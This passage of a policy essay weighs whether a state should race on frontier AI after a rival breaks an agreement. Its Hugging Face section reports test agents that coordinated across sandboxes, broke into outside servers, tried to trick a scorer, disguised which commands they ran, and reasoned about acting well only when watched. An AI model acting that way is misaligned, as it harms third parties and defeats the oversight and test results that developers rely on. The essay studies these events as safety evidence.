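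In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also keep adjusting their speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports three main results: a low risk of shared disaster can sustain a race forever, a high risk rules this out, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a moderate pace. The last result suggests that a responder that has just found a data center it didn't know about would have more trouble keeping to a moderate pace.

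A two-player model also leaves out other possible racers. Russia, a European coalition or a large company might join a race that the breach had made acceptable, and the responder's decision to match the breacher could influence them as much as the breacher. Officials and companies within each country also have their own interests. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American president who faces an election every four years and may prefer a policy that looks strong now to one that is safer in the long run.

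In the models, both sides also usually have the same view of the danger, which is hard to believe after a breach. The breacher may have cheated because it thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or because it thinks losing would be nearly as bad. Either way, it would read the table above differently from a responder that signed the agreement out of fear. Each government could then choose correctly by its own estimates, and the one less worried about losing control would race.

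## Evidence that the danger is real and grows under competition

There is plenty of evidence about the danger of AI, though governments could disagree over what it shows. Thousands of researchers have estimated the risk, and AI systems have begun to misbehave outside the laboratory. There is much less evidence on whether competition makes developers careless, and most of it concerns companies rather than states.

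### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the most often quoted figures, which come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Assuming that somebody would eventually build AI that outperforms people at nearly every task, respondents divided 100% probability among its possible long-run effects on humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

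Respondents also estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in one of three versions of the question.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

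The question about control is the closest to the danger that matters here, but the answers to it don't fit with the others. The median for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a few words about control seem to have raised the typical answer. The medians in the 2022 survey differed in the same way.

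Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording affects the answers and that experts in a subject often forecast badly. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, objecting that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many skeptics did the same, the results overstate how worried the field was.

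A later and larger survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% of researchers named existential risk and 4% alignment and control. About 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

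These results conflict with the 2023 survey less than they seem to. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities because they think such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. Their survey is good evidence that few researchers had loss of control foremost in mind in 2024, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely loss of control is.

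Researchers' views also vary with how much they know about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried tended to be the least familiar with AI safety ideas, but the survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

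Researchers were split on the speed of AI progress, the issue that matters most for the case against racing. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming every project changed speed equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Some of those who wanted more speed may have been thinking of medicine rather than safety, and the question did not cover the corner-cutting that a race might bring. Even so, the survey does not show that the profession as a whole thought slowing down was safer.

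### How 5% became 15%

Roussel and colleagues base their model's 15% chance of losing control on surveys like these, but the derivation is weak. They start from a median of about 5% for human extinction and argue that the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction, such as permanent loss of control, must be significantly higher. They then cite the 38% to 51% of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, and an older survey that put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. From these figures they conclude that 15% is an "evidence-based estimate".

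No calculation connects the figures. The 38% to 51% is a share of researchers rather than a probability, and the 31% includes outcomes that are merely bad. The 5% comes from direct questions that covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The mean answers to those questions ran from 14% to 19%, which is close to Roussel and colleagues' number, though they don't mention this. A minority of very pessimistic respondents pulls those means far above the medians.

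A bigger problem is that the model uses the 15% for a state that races, but respondents weren't asked about a race. They estimated the danger over the whole future of AI, however people develop it. The 15% may be roughly right for a racing state if most of them expected a race, but the figure should be higher if they expected careful development.

The effect of the risk estimate depends on where the danger comes from. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a power level with its rival should hold back if it considers catastrophe bad enough. Lowering the risk from 15% to 5% reduces that threshold slightly, from 2.2 to 1.7. If each project instead carries its own independent risk, the same change raises the threshold from 2.8 to 9.5, so a government would have to consider catastrophe more than three times as bad as before to justify holding back. The surveys can't establish whether the right figure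 is 5%, 15% or something else, so they can't show whether a state should match a breach.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* said experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was but broadly agreed that AI at the time wasn't capable of it. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's servers.

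The test, ExploitGym, requires an AI agent to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag, by finding and exploiting a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks were so hard that none of its models had ever solved them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

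METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what happened. On July 8, an agent that had concluded it couldn't solve its task by legitimate means left a message in a software store that the other sandboxes could reach. More than 50 agents replied within hours, and they soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board in the week of July 7 to 13, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents found login credentials that users had exposed on the internet, exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and took some private data.

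The agents already had the flags when the attack began. Their written reasoning shows that they most often joined it to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some had read online that the scorer checked whether an agent had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack didn't improve any agent's score.

Agents also tried to make their cheating look legitimate. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, although the examples the investigators saw were simple attempts that anyone could spot. The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

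Agents also influenced each other. OpenAI describes one agent that noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and went ahead. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left.

The investigation was narrow. According to METR's report, two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and mostly examined a single week of the agents' activity. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the break-in from the investigation. The agents' actions that week are fairly well established, but the explanation of why OpenAI failed to prevent them comes mostly from OpenAI.

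By that explanation, people were slow to understand what they were seeing. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May 12, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. In early July the agents' activity crashed the software store, and OpenAI's engineers rebuilt it, erasing the messages without understanding their significance. The agents had a new message board within days. OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until July 20, after agents had gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

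The incident supports some of what people fear about superintelligence. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, gathering access, credentials and collaborators in pursuit of a trivial goal. This is much as the theory of misalignment predicts, since it holds that a system with almost any goal will try to gain the means to reach it. OpenAI also found that unauthorized messages and attempts to probe its systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced some of this behavior. The incident harmed the developer as well as an outsider, a small example of the shared harm that makes matching risky.

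But a swarm of agents trying to raise a test score is very different from a system that people can't stop, and OpenAI's staff did stop this one. The agents were also running without many of the company's usual protections. In later tests, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of task ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. OpenAI also hadn't been running its monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, on the tests that led to the break-in. By late August it had connected the monitors to automatic alerts, and it concluded that the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

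These results support the view that the risk is manageable, because precautions that OpenAI already used on its products, or put in place within weeks, would probably have prevented the attack. They are less reassuring about far more capable systems. A hundredfold reduction leaves the expected number of incidents unchanged if developers run a hundred times as many agents. This kind of monitoring also works only if agents write down what they are doing, and a more capable system might not.

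A system may also reason about how people will test it, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". In July this made the agents behave worse, and anyone could read the reasoning. A more capable system could use the same ability to behave well only while its developers were checking. Good test results would then be weaker evidence of safety just when a government in a race most wanted to rely on them.

Developers other than OpenAI have had such problems too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence in its own records that its models had also breached real systems during tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If a responder and a breacher both trained their models in the usual way, both should therefore expect some misbehavior of this kind.

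### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI blamed the July incident on missing safeguards, impossible tasks and poor communication between its teams rather than on haste, so the incident doesn't show that competition makes AI more dangerous. The safety policies of AI companies are better evidence on competition, because the companies have had to decide in advance what to do if a rival is less careful.

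Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The company replaced that policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

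Anthropic's reasoning in its policy closely resembles the case for matching a breach. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument assumes that a careful developer's own project adds little to the danger, or that its safety work offsets the danger it adds. Anthropic asserts this but estimates neither effect.

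Anthropic also states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". So it gave up its unilateral promise to pause because it expected rivals to be careless, not because one had already forced it to. If governments behaved the same way, an AI agreement could weaken before anyone broke it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He considers blaming competition for the change an oversimplification, but not wrong. The new policy added public risk reports and outside reviews of them, and Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Competition clearly weakened Anthropic's promise to stop, but it is much less clear that the company's day-to-day safety work has suffered.

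OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 policy that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

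These conditions are stricter than any that advocates of national racing have proposed. OpenAI would in effect have to show that relaxing its own requirements added little to the danger its rival had already created. A government could adopt the same test before matching a breach, although it would find it much harder to announce its decision if the work was secret. The policy also leaves OpenAI to judge how much danger it is adding, and a company under pressure is a poor judge of that.

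OpenAI may change or remove the clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the policy, its Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach, but in August it announced that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds in it. Google DeepMind's policy had a similar provision in 2025, as Brundage noted. None of these policies shows how a company would behave if a rival released a dangerous system, but a clause that permits relaxation makes it easier to argue for relaxing.

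### Whether competition has reduced care

There is little direct evidence that safety effort has fallen. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure to release models before rivals could explain this, but so could automating more of the tests, which OpenAI's framework allows. Review time is therefore a poor measure of care unless we also know what the reviewers stopped checking.

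People inside the companies said in July, in the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, that competition limits what each company can do alone. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, according to Fortune (2026). The statement had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic by the time Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Executives have an interest in blaming competition for choices they also made for profit, but their testimony is more credible because they were asking for tools that could slow their own companies down.

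However, OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows that a leading company can slow down while its rivals keep working, at least for a while. OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it meant to release, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and moved staff to security and alignment. It said this caused significant costs and delays to its research.

The circumstances were unusual, though, because OpenAI had just had a public accident and had separately concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It also warned that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities, so it had reason to think a long delay would shrink its lead. Governments might behave similarly after a breach. A frightening accident at home could slow a racing state for a time, provided the state survived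 it.

### Doubts about the danger and the race

Some skeptics doubt that AI will ever become powerful enough for people to lose control of it in a lasting way. O'Donovan and colleagues think that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, whose harms come mainly from how people use it. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, call a 2025 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad one of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves itself. They also note the view that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement and production. The researchers in the 2023 survey were also cautious about such a leap. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people within two years of first outperforming them at nearly everything, and a 60% chance that it would do so within thirty years of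 that point.

If progress is gradual, developers have more chances to learn from failures like the one in July while the systems are still weak enough to stop, which would make a responder's race less dangerous. But the surveys behind this view are from 2023 and 2024, and AI has improved quickly since then. OpenAI now says that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Few experts believed this about the models available in mid-2025.

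Other skeptics accept the danger but doubt that a competitor has to be careless to win. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD rather than ruining the car industry. He also doubts that speed gains a country much, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On this view, a government could compete hard and still enforce strict safety rules.

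Abiri doesn't think that governments in a race usually do this. He argues that fear of losing leads them to dismantle their rules, partly because deregulation suits technology companies and gives politicians a simple story. So his evidence shows only that states can race without cutting safety. In his car example, governments also had to force companies to address a public harm, so it doesn't show that competition alone rewards care.

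Customers reward reliability, since few businesses want an agent that cheats or leaks their data. The July incident suggests that this incentive mainly affects the products a company sells. OpenAI had strong protections on its products, but it tested an internal research model, which it never meant to release, without many of them. Customers would not see most of the work in a state's crash program. The state's armed forces would presumably want reliable systems, but an accident could happen during training, long before they received one.

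## Whether other reprisals also harm the state that makes them

Most reprisals do some harm to the state that makes them. Missiles endanger more than their targets, and several other responses governments have made to their rivals do so even more. So if matching an AI breach differs from an ordinary arms race, the reason must be narrower than the supposed one, which is that a missile endangers only its target.

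A fair comparison has to separate building a weapon from using it. A state that answers an AI breach by racing builds something without attacking anyone, so its closest equivalent is a state that builds more missiles because its rival did.

### What missiles do to their owners

On September 18, 1980, a 21-year-old repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket from a wrench. It fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, which began to spray fuel. Two mechanics went in to stop the leak. The vapor caught fire, the missile exploded and one of the men died. The warhead, more than 600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, landed 200 yards from the silo without detonating. The political scientist Scott Sagan retells the story in *On the Brink*, his review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's book on the accident.

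Sagan argues that extra safeguards can make people careless. In August 2007, a bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. Nobody had checked what kind of missiles they were, because everybody assumed somebody else would. The pilots thought they were carrying conventional weapons, so they wouldn't have followed the nuclear emergency procedures if something had gone wrong.

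False alarms could have done far more damage. On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow reached the live screens of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and within eight minutes NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The following June, false warnings that the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent computer chip led bomber crews to start their engines.

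During one of these alarms, an aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

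In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used once-classified archives to argue that the good safety record of nuclear weapons hides many close calls. He thinks the false alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. But people caught each mistake in time, partly because radars and satellites showed nothing unusual. If Washington had launched its missiles by mistake, Soviet missiles fired in return would have done most of the damage to American cities.

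Making the weapons has harmed their owner more directly. The congressional auditor GAO (2026) reported that the US Department of Energy expects to spend more than half a trillion dollars to finish cleaning up sites contaminated by nuclear weapons production and energy research. Some of the waste threatens water supplies and could remain dangerous for thousands of years.

So a missile can harm the state that owns it without enemy action. But a single accident would probably devastate one region at most, and nuclear waste does its damage slowly. An arsenal could destroy the state that built it only through a nuclear war.

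### Starving after a successful attack

Firing nuclear missiles might be self-destructive even if nobody fired back. Soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise above the weather, where rain could not wash it out. It could stay there for years, leaving the ground colder and drier, and harvests would fail in countries that no bomb had hit. In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) concluded that a nuclear attack by either Russia or the United States "could be suicidal".

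In *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) estimated the damage to a nuclear attacker that suffered no retaliation. They combined estimates of how much material would burn, how much of it would become soot high in the atmosphere, and how crops would respond. They also assumed strict rationing, which saves as many people as possible. Their average estimates were that no Americans would starve if the United States used 100 weapons, 140,000 would if it used 1,000, and 5 million would if it used 7,000. The possible outcomes for 7,000 weapons ranged from no starvation to far more than 5 million deaths.

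Five million deaths would be a catastrophe, but less than 2% of the American population, so on these numbers the attack would not be suicide for the United States. Pearce (2020), in *Nuclear war could be devastating for the U.S.*, estimated much heavier losses for other attackers: 60% of the population for North Korea, 70% for China and 80% for Israel. Those figures depend on the extra assumption that trade and industry collapse and farmers fall back on preindustrial yields. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* also warns that food, trade and finance could fail far from any explosion, but a complete collapse of industry in a country that had not been bombed is a pessimistic guess.

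*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (2023), by Robock, Xia and colleagues, describes a much larger war, in which 4,400 weapons put 150 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. More than 90% of the people in the United States, Russia and China would starve. Bombs also hit all three countries in that war, so it can't be used to estimate the harm a lone attacker would do to itself.

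Researchers mainly disagree about how much soot would rise high enough. Pearce and Denkenberger's model gives about 4 million tons for 100 weapons, but they cite another estimate of 23 million tons from the 144 warheads on one American submarine. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) includes no modeling of its own, but found that the uncertainty grows at every step from the explosion to the famine and is especially large for the fires and how societies would react.

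Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting a strategy that depends on being able to strike first, though he grants that neither side is politically neutral and that some of the doubts are fair. The notice for Toon's lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), criticizes US federal agencies for not setting up a research program on the subject. The United States has therefore kept its arsenal for decades without seriously trying to learn whether using it would starve Americans. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

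The theory also applies less well to the attack a military planner would be most likely to consider, a first strike on the enemy's missiles. Many of those missiles are far from cities and have little around them that burns, so striking them would produce less smoke. Pearce and Denkenberger acknowledge this and reply that threatening silos deters less than threatening cities. That may be true, but it doesn't change how much smoke a strike on silos would produce.

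Robock and colleagues believe that knowing about nuclear winter made leaders more careful. Mikhail Gorbachev later described the scientists' models as "a great stimulus to us", and Ronald Reagan mentioned them in a 1985 interview. Both men had other reasons to end the arms race, and Robock and colleagues admit they can't measure how much their recent work has reduced the chance of nuclear war. Still, the episode offers some hope that governments will take seriously a danger their own weapons pose to their people, even when scientists disagree about how large the danger is.

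A missile is still not dangerous in the way that advanced AI might be, because a government can own nuclear weapons for eighty years, and gain whatever security they offer, without ever creating the soot that using them could produce.

### Testing bombs over one's own head

Nuclear testing is a closer parallel, because it harms people without any attack. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. Each had only made its own promise to stop, and President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again, began on September 1, and on October 30 exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history.

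President Kennedy answered in stages. On September 3, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere. Two days later, after further Soviet tests, he ordered American testing to resume underground, where the rock would trap most of the radioactive material. In March 1962 he announced that the United States would also test in the atmosphere unless the Soviet Union accepted a treaty. The atmospheric tests began over the Pacific on April 25. The United States carried out 96 tests of all kinds that year, more than in any other.

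One reprisal, an American nuclear test called Starfish Prime, hurt the United States in a way that few people had expected. The bomb exploded about 250 miles above the Pacific on July 9, 1962. It put out streetlights in Hawaii and left a belt of radiation that damaged several satellites, including American ones and Britain's first, Ariel 1.

Fallout from the Pacific tests mixed with fallout from the larger Soviet ones and came down across the Northern Hemisphere, including on Americans. The best-known estimates of harm at home concern earlier tests in Nevada. *National Cancer Institute summary report about estimated exposures and thyroid doses* (Hundahl, 1998) gives an average thyroid dose of 1 to 4 rad from the tests of 1951 to 1958. The institute estimated in 1997 that radioactive iodine from Nevada could have caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, and the Los Angeles Times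 (2003) reported that later government research did not challenge that range. The harm from Kennedy's decision was probably much smaller because he kept the large explosions far from the mainland, but the Nevada estimates show that a government can injure a great many of its own people just by testing weapons.

The fallout from each nuclear test simply added to the total, whichever country carried out the test, so Washington could roughly estimate how much its own tests would add to the fallout from Moscow's. It judged the increase acceptable because it wanted to learn about its weapons from the tests.

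Matching the Soviet tests didn't end the hope of an agreement either. In August 1963, less than two years after those tests resumed, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The governments could therefore go on improving their bombs while sparing their own citizens most of the fallout. This compromise was possible because they could get the measurements they needed from a test without releasing that fallout.

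### Debris that hits everyone's satellites

A country that destroys a satellite to test a weapon leaves fragments that can strike any satellite crossing the same orbit, including the country's own. In January 2007, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites more than 500 miles up, creating over 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Many of them will stay in orbit for decades.

Thirteen months later, the United States shot down a failing spy satellite of its own. U.S. officials said the satellite's fuel tank might hurt somebody on the ground, but many observers took the shot as an answer to China. If it was, it was a careful one, because the satellite was only about 150 miles up, low enough that most of the debris burned up within weeks.

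On November 15, 2021, Russia destroyed a dead Soviet satellite about 300 miles up, producing more than 1,500 trackable pieces. The seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules in case debris hit the station. This time the United States did not respond with a test of its own. In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the country would no longer carry out destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites, and more than thirty other countries later made the same pledge. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for such a commitment, while Russia and China voted against it.

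With the pledge, the United States refused to add to a shared danger and tried to make that refusal a rule for everybody, but this was an easier choice than a government answering an AI breach might face. No treaty had forbidden the Russian test, so Washington wasn't deciding how to respond to a broken agreement. It had shown in 2008 that its missiles could hit a satellite, so it would have learned little from doing so again. It depended on satellites more than any other country did, so it had the most to lose from debris. The pledge also allows the United States to keep and develop the weapon, while a government that held back on frontier AI after a breach might be giving up the capability itself.

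### Germs and gas

In June 1943, Franklin Roosevelt publicly threatened to retaliate in kind if the Axis powers used chemical weapons. That December, German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying about 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The Allies had sent the bombs to Italy so that they could retaliate if Germany used gas first. The mustard agent spread through the harbor and injured more than 600 Allied servicemen and sailors, over 80 of whom died. Germany never used gas on the battlefield in that war, so the Allies suffered these casualties while preparing for a reprisal they never carried out.

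Chemical weapons were also risky at home. In March 1968, about 6,000 sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, soon after the Army tested nerve agent there.

In November 1969, Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons completely, even for retaliation, warning that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons but kept the option of retaliating with them. George H. W. Bush gave up that option in May 1991, promising that the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason once a treaty banning them took effect. The treaty took effect in 1997, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

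Biological weapons are the only one of these cases in which the responder chose not to match a major treaty breach. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a huge secret program that violated it. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people who lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States publicly questioned that explanation in 1980, and at the end of the decade a defector told Britain how large the program was. The United States and Britain privately pressed the Soviet Union to close it. Neither resumed making biological weapons, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

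The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed the breacher's own citizens, as critics of an AI race would predict. Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the disaster stayed local. Soviet scientists also worked on smallpox, and a smallpox leak could have spread to every country, including those that had kept the treaty.

The American restraint is encouraging, but Nixon had strong reason to think the United States would lose little by it. The country could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and its generals had never found much use for a weapon that acts slowly and might drift back over their own troops. The germ weapons the Soviet Union produced at Sverdlovsk were unlikely to give it decisive power over a nuclear-armed rival. Advocates of matching an AI breach believe superintelligence would give a state that kind of power. If they are right, a responder that gave up frontier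 AI might have no stronger weapon to use instead.

### Taxing one's own buyers

Retaliatory tariffs are probably the most common way a state harms itself in foreign policy. When China puts a 125% tariff on American goods, a Chinese company that imports $100 of them owes another $125 to its own government. The American seller may lose the sale or have to cut its price, which is the point of the tariff, but the Chinese buyer also pays more or goes without the goods.

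In April 2025, the United States and China raised their tariffs on each other within days until the American rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. China said it would ignore any further American increases because American goods could no longer sell there at such prices. It also reportedly exempted some medicines and computer chips that Chinese buyers needed. On May 12, the two governments agreed to cut the rates to 30% and 10%, initially for 90 days.

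China thus matched the American tariffs while doing so put pressure on Washington, and stopped when further increases would have achieved nothing. It also reduced the harm to its own buyers. Reversing course took about five weeks. The companies that went bankrupt in the meantime didn't come back, but a new tariff schedule could mostly undo what either country had done. Tariffs also raise some revenue for the government that imposes them and protect local producers from competition.

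Tariffs hurt both sides without creating a shared danger. When the United States or China imposes a tariff, it raises prices for its own buyers, whereas fallout, debris or an out-of-control AI system could harm people in either country, whoever was responsible. Climate treaties resemble the AI case more closely in this respect, because states that punish a breach share the damage.

### What sets AI apart

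The table compares these reprisals with racing to build superintelligence, the most dangerous way of matching an AI breach.

| Reprisal | Can it do harm without use against the rival? | Could it destroy the responder? | Can the responder reverse it? | What else does the responder gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building more nuclear missiles | Yes, through accidents and waste | Only through a nuclear war | Mostly, though the waste remains | Deterrence |
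| Testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere | Yes, through fallout | No | It can stop, but can't undo the exposure | Better weapons |
| Destroying a satellite in a test | Yes, through debris | No | Debris may last for weeks or decades | Proof that the weapon works |
| Making biological weapons | Yes, through leaks | Possibly, if the disease is contagious | Not once an epidemic has spread | Little, if it has nuclear weapons |
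| Making chemical weapons | Yes, through leaks | No | Yes, but destroying them takes decades | Little, if it has nuclear weapons |
| Imposing tariffs | Yes, through higher prices | No | Yes, within weeks | Revenue and protection for local producers |
| Racing to superintelligence | Yes, if developers lose control | Possibly | Not after a lasting loss of control | Perhaps decisive economic and military power |

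Every reprisal in the table can harm the state that makes it, even if it is never used against the rival, so this risk is not unique to AI reprisals. A government that rejected matching an AI breach just because doing so would also hurt its own country would have to reject most of the ordinary tools of foreign policy.

Very few of the other cases could harm the state responsible as much as AI could. A contagious germ weapon could devastate the country that made it, even without a war or a decision to use it. A large nuclear attack might also devastate the country that launched it if the more pessimistic climate models are right, but only after somebody had decided to launch it. AI could do harm on this scale only if it can become powerful enough to escape control permanently, which the surveys and incidents so far make plausible but don't settle.

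AI differs most clearly from germ weapons in what the responder stands to gain. The United States could leave the Soviet germ program unmatched because it didn't much want such weapons. With superintelligence, the responder wants the same system that might destroy it. The system's ability to act by itself would make it both valuable and hard to stop. Unlike a missile, which provides deterrence while it sits in its silo, an AI system provides very little until somebody runs it.

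An advocate of matching could object that a superintelligence that stayed under control would bring the benefits without the disaster. Every atmospheric nuclear test released some fallout, whereas the harm from an AI race is possible but not certain. The objection is right, so much depends on whether developers can find a way to contain the danger from AI, as rock contained the fallout from underground tests. If they could contain most of it without slowing down much, matching a breach might resemble Kennedy's decision of September 1961 to test underground. If the only reliable precaution were to build less capable systems, a government would have to give up the benefits of superintelligence to avoid the danger.

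The older cases also suggest that self-harm alone seldom decides what a government does. The United States accepted fallout in 1962 because it wanted the test results. It gave up germ weapons, gas and destructive satellite tests when it had little use for them or had already learned what it needed. These are only a few choices by one country, and other cases might show a different pattern. But if this one holds, a government that believed superintelligence would bring decisive power would be likely to match a breach even if it understood the danger. That potential power, AI's most distinctive feature, would then make matching both more dangerous and harder to resist.

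In most of the older cases, governments could also watch the harm build up. Scientists measured fallout in milk and children's teeth, radars track debris, and buyers notice higher prices. Public alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty while the damage was still limited. A loss of control over AI might also give warnings, as OpenAI's runaway agents did in July, but the most serious failure could come suddenly, after years in which racing had seemed harmless.

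Before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that resembles an AI race in nearly every column of the table. Such a fire would have killed everybody, Americans included, without any attack on an enemy, and nobody could have put it out. The test was also how the government would get the weapon it wanted. But Manhattan Project physicists could calculate how much energy a spreading fire would lose, and they concluded that it would die out. Nobody yet knows how to do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

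## Limited matching and answers of another kind

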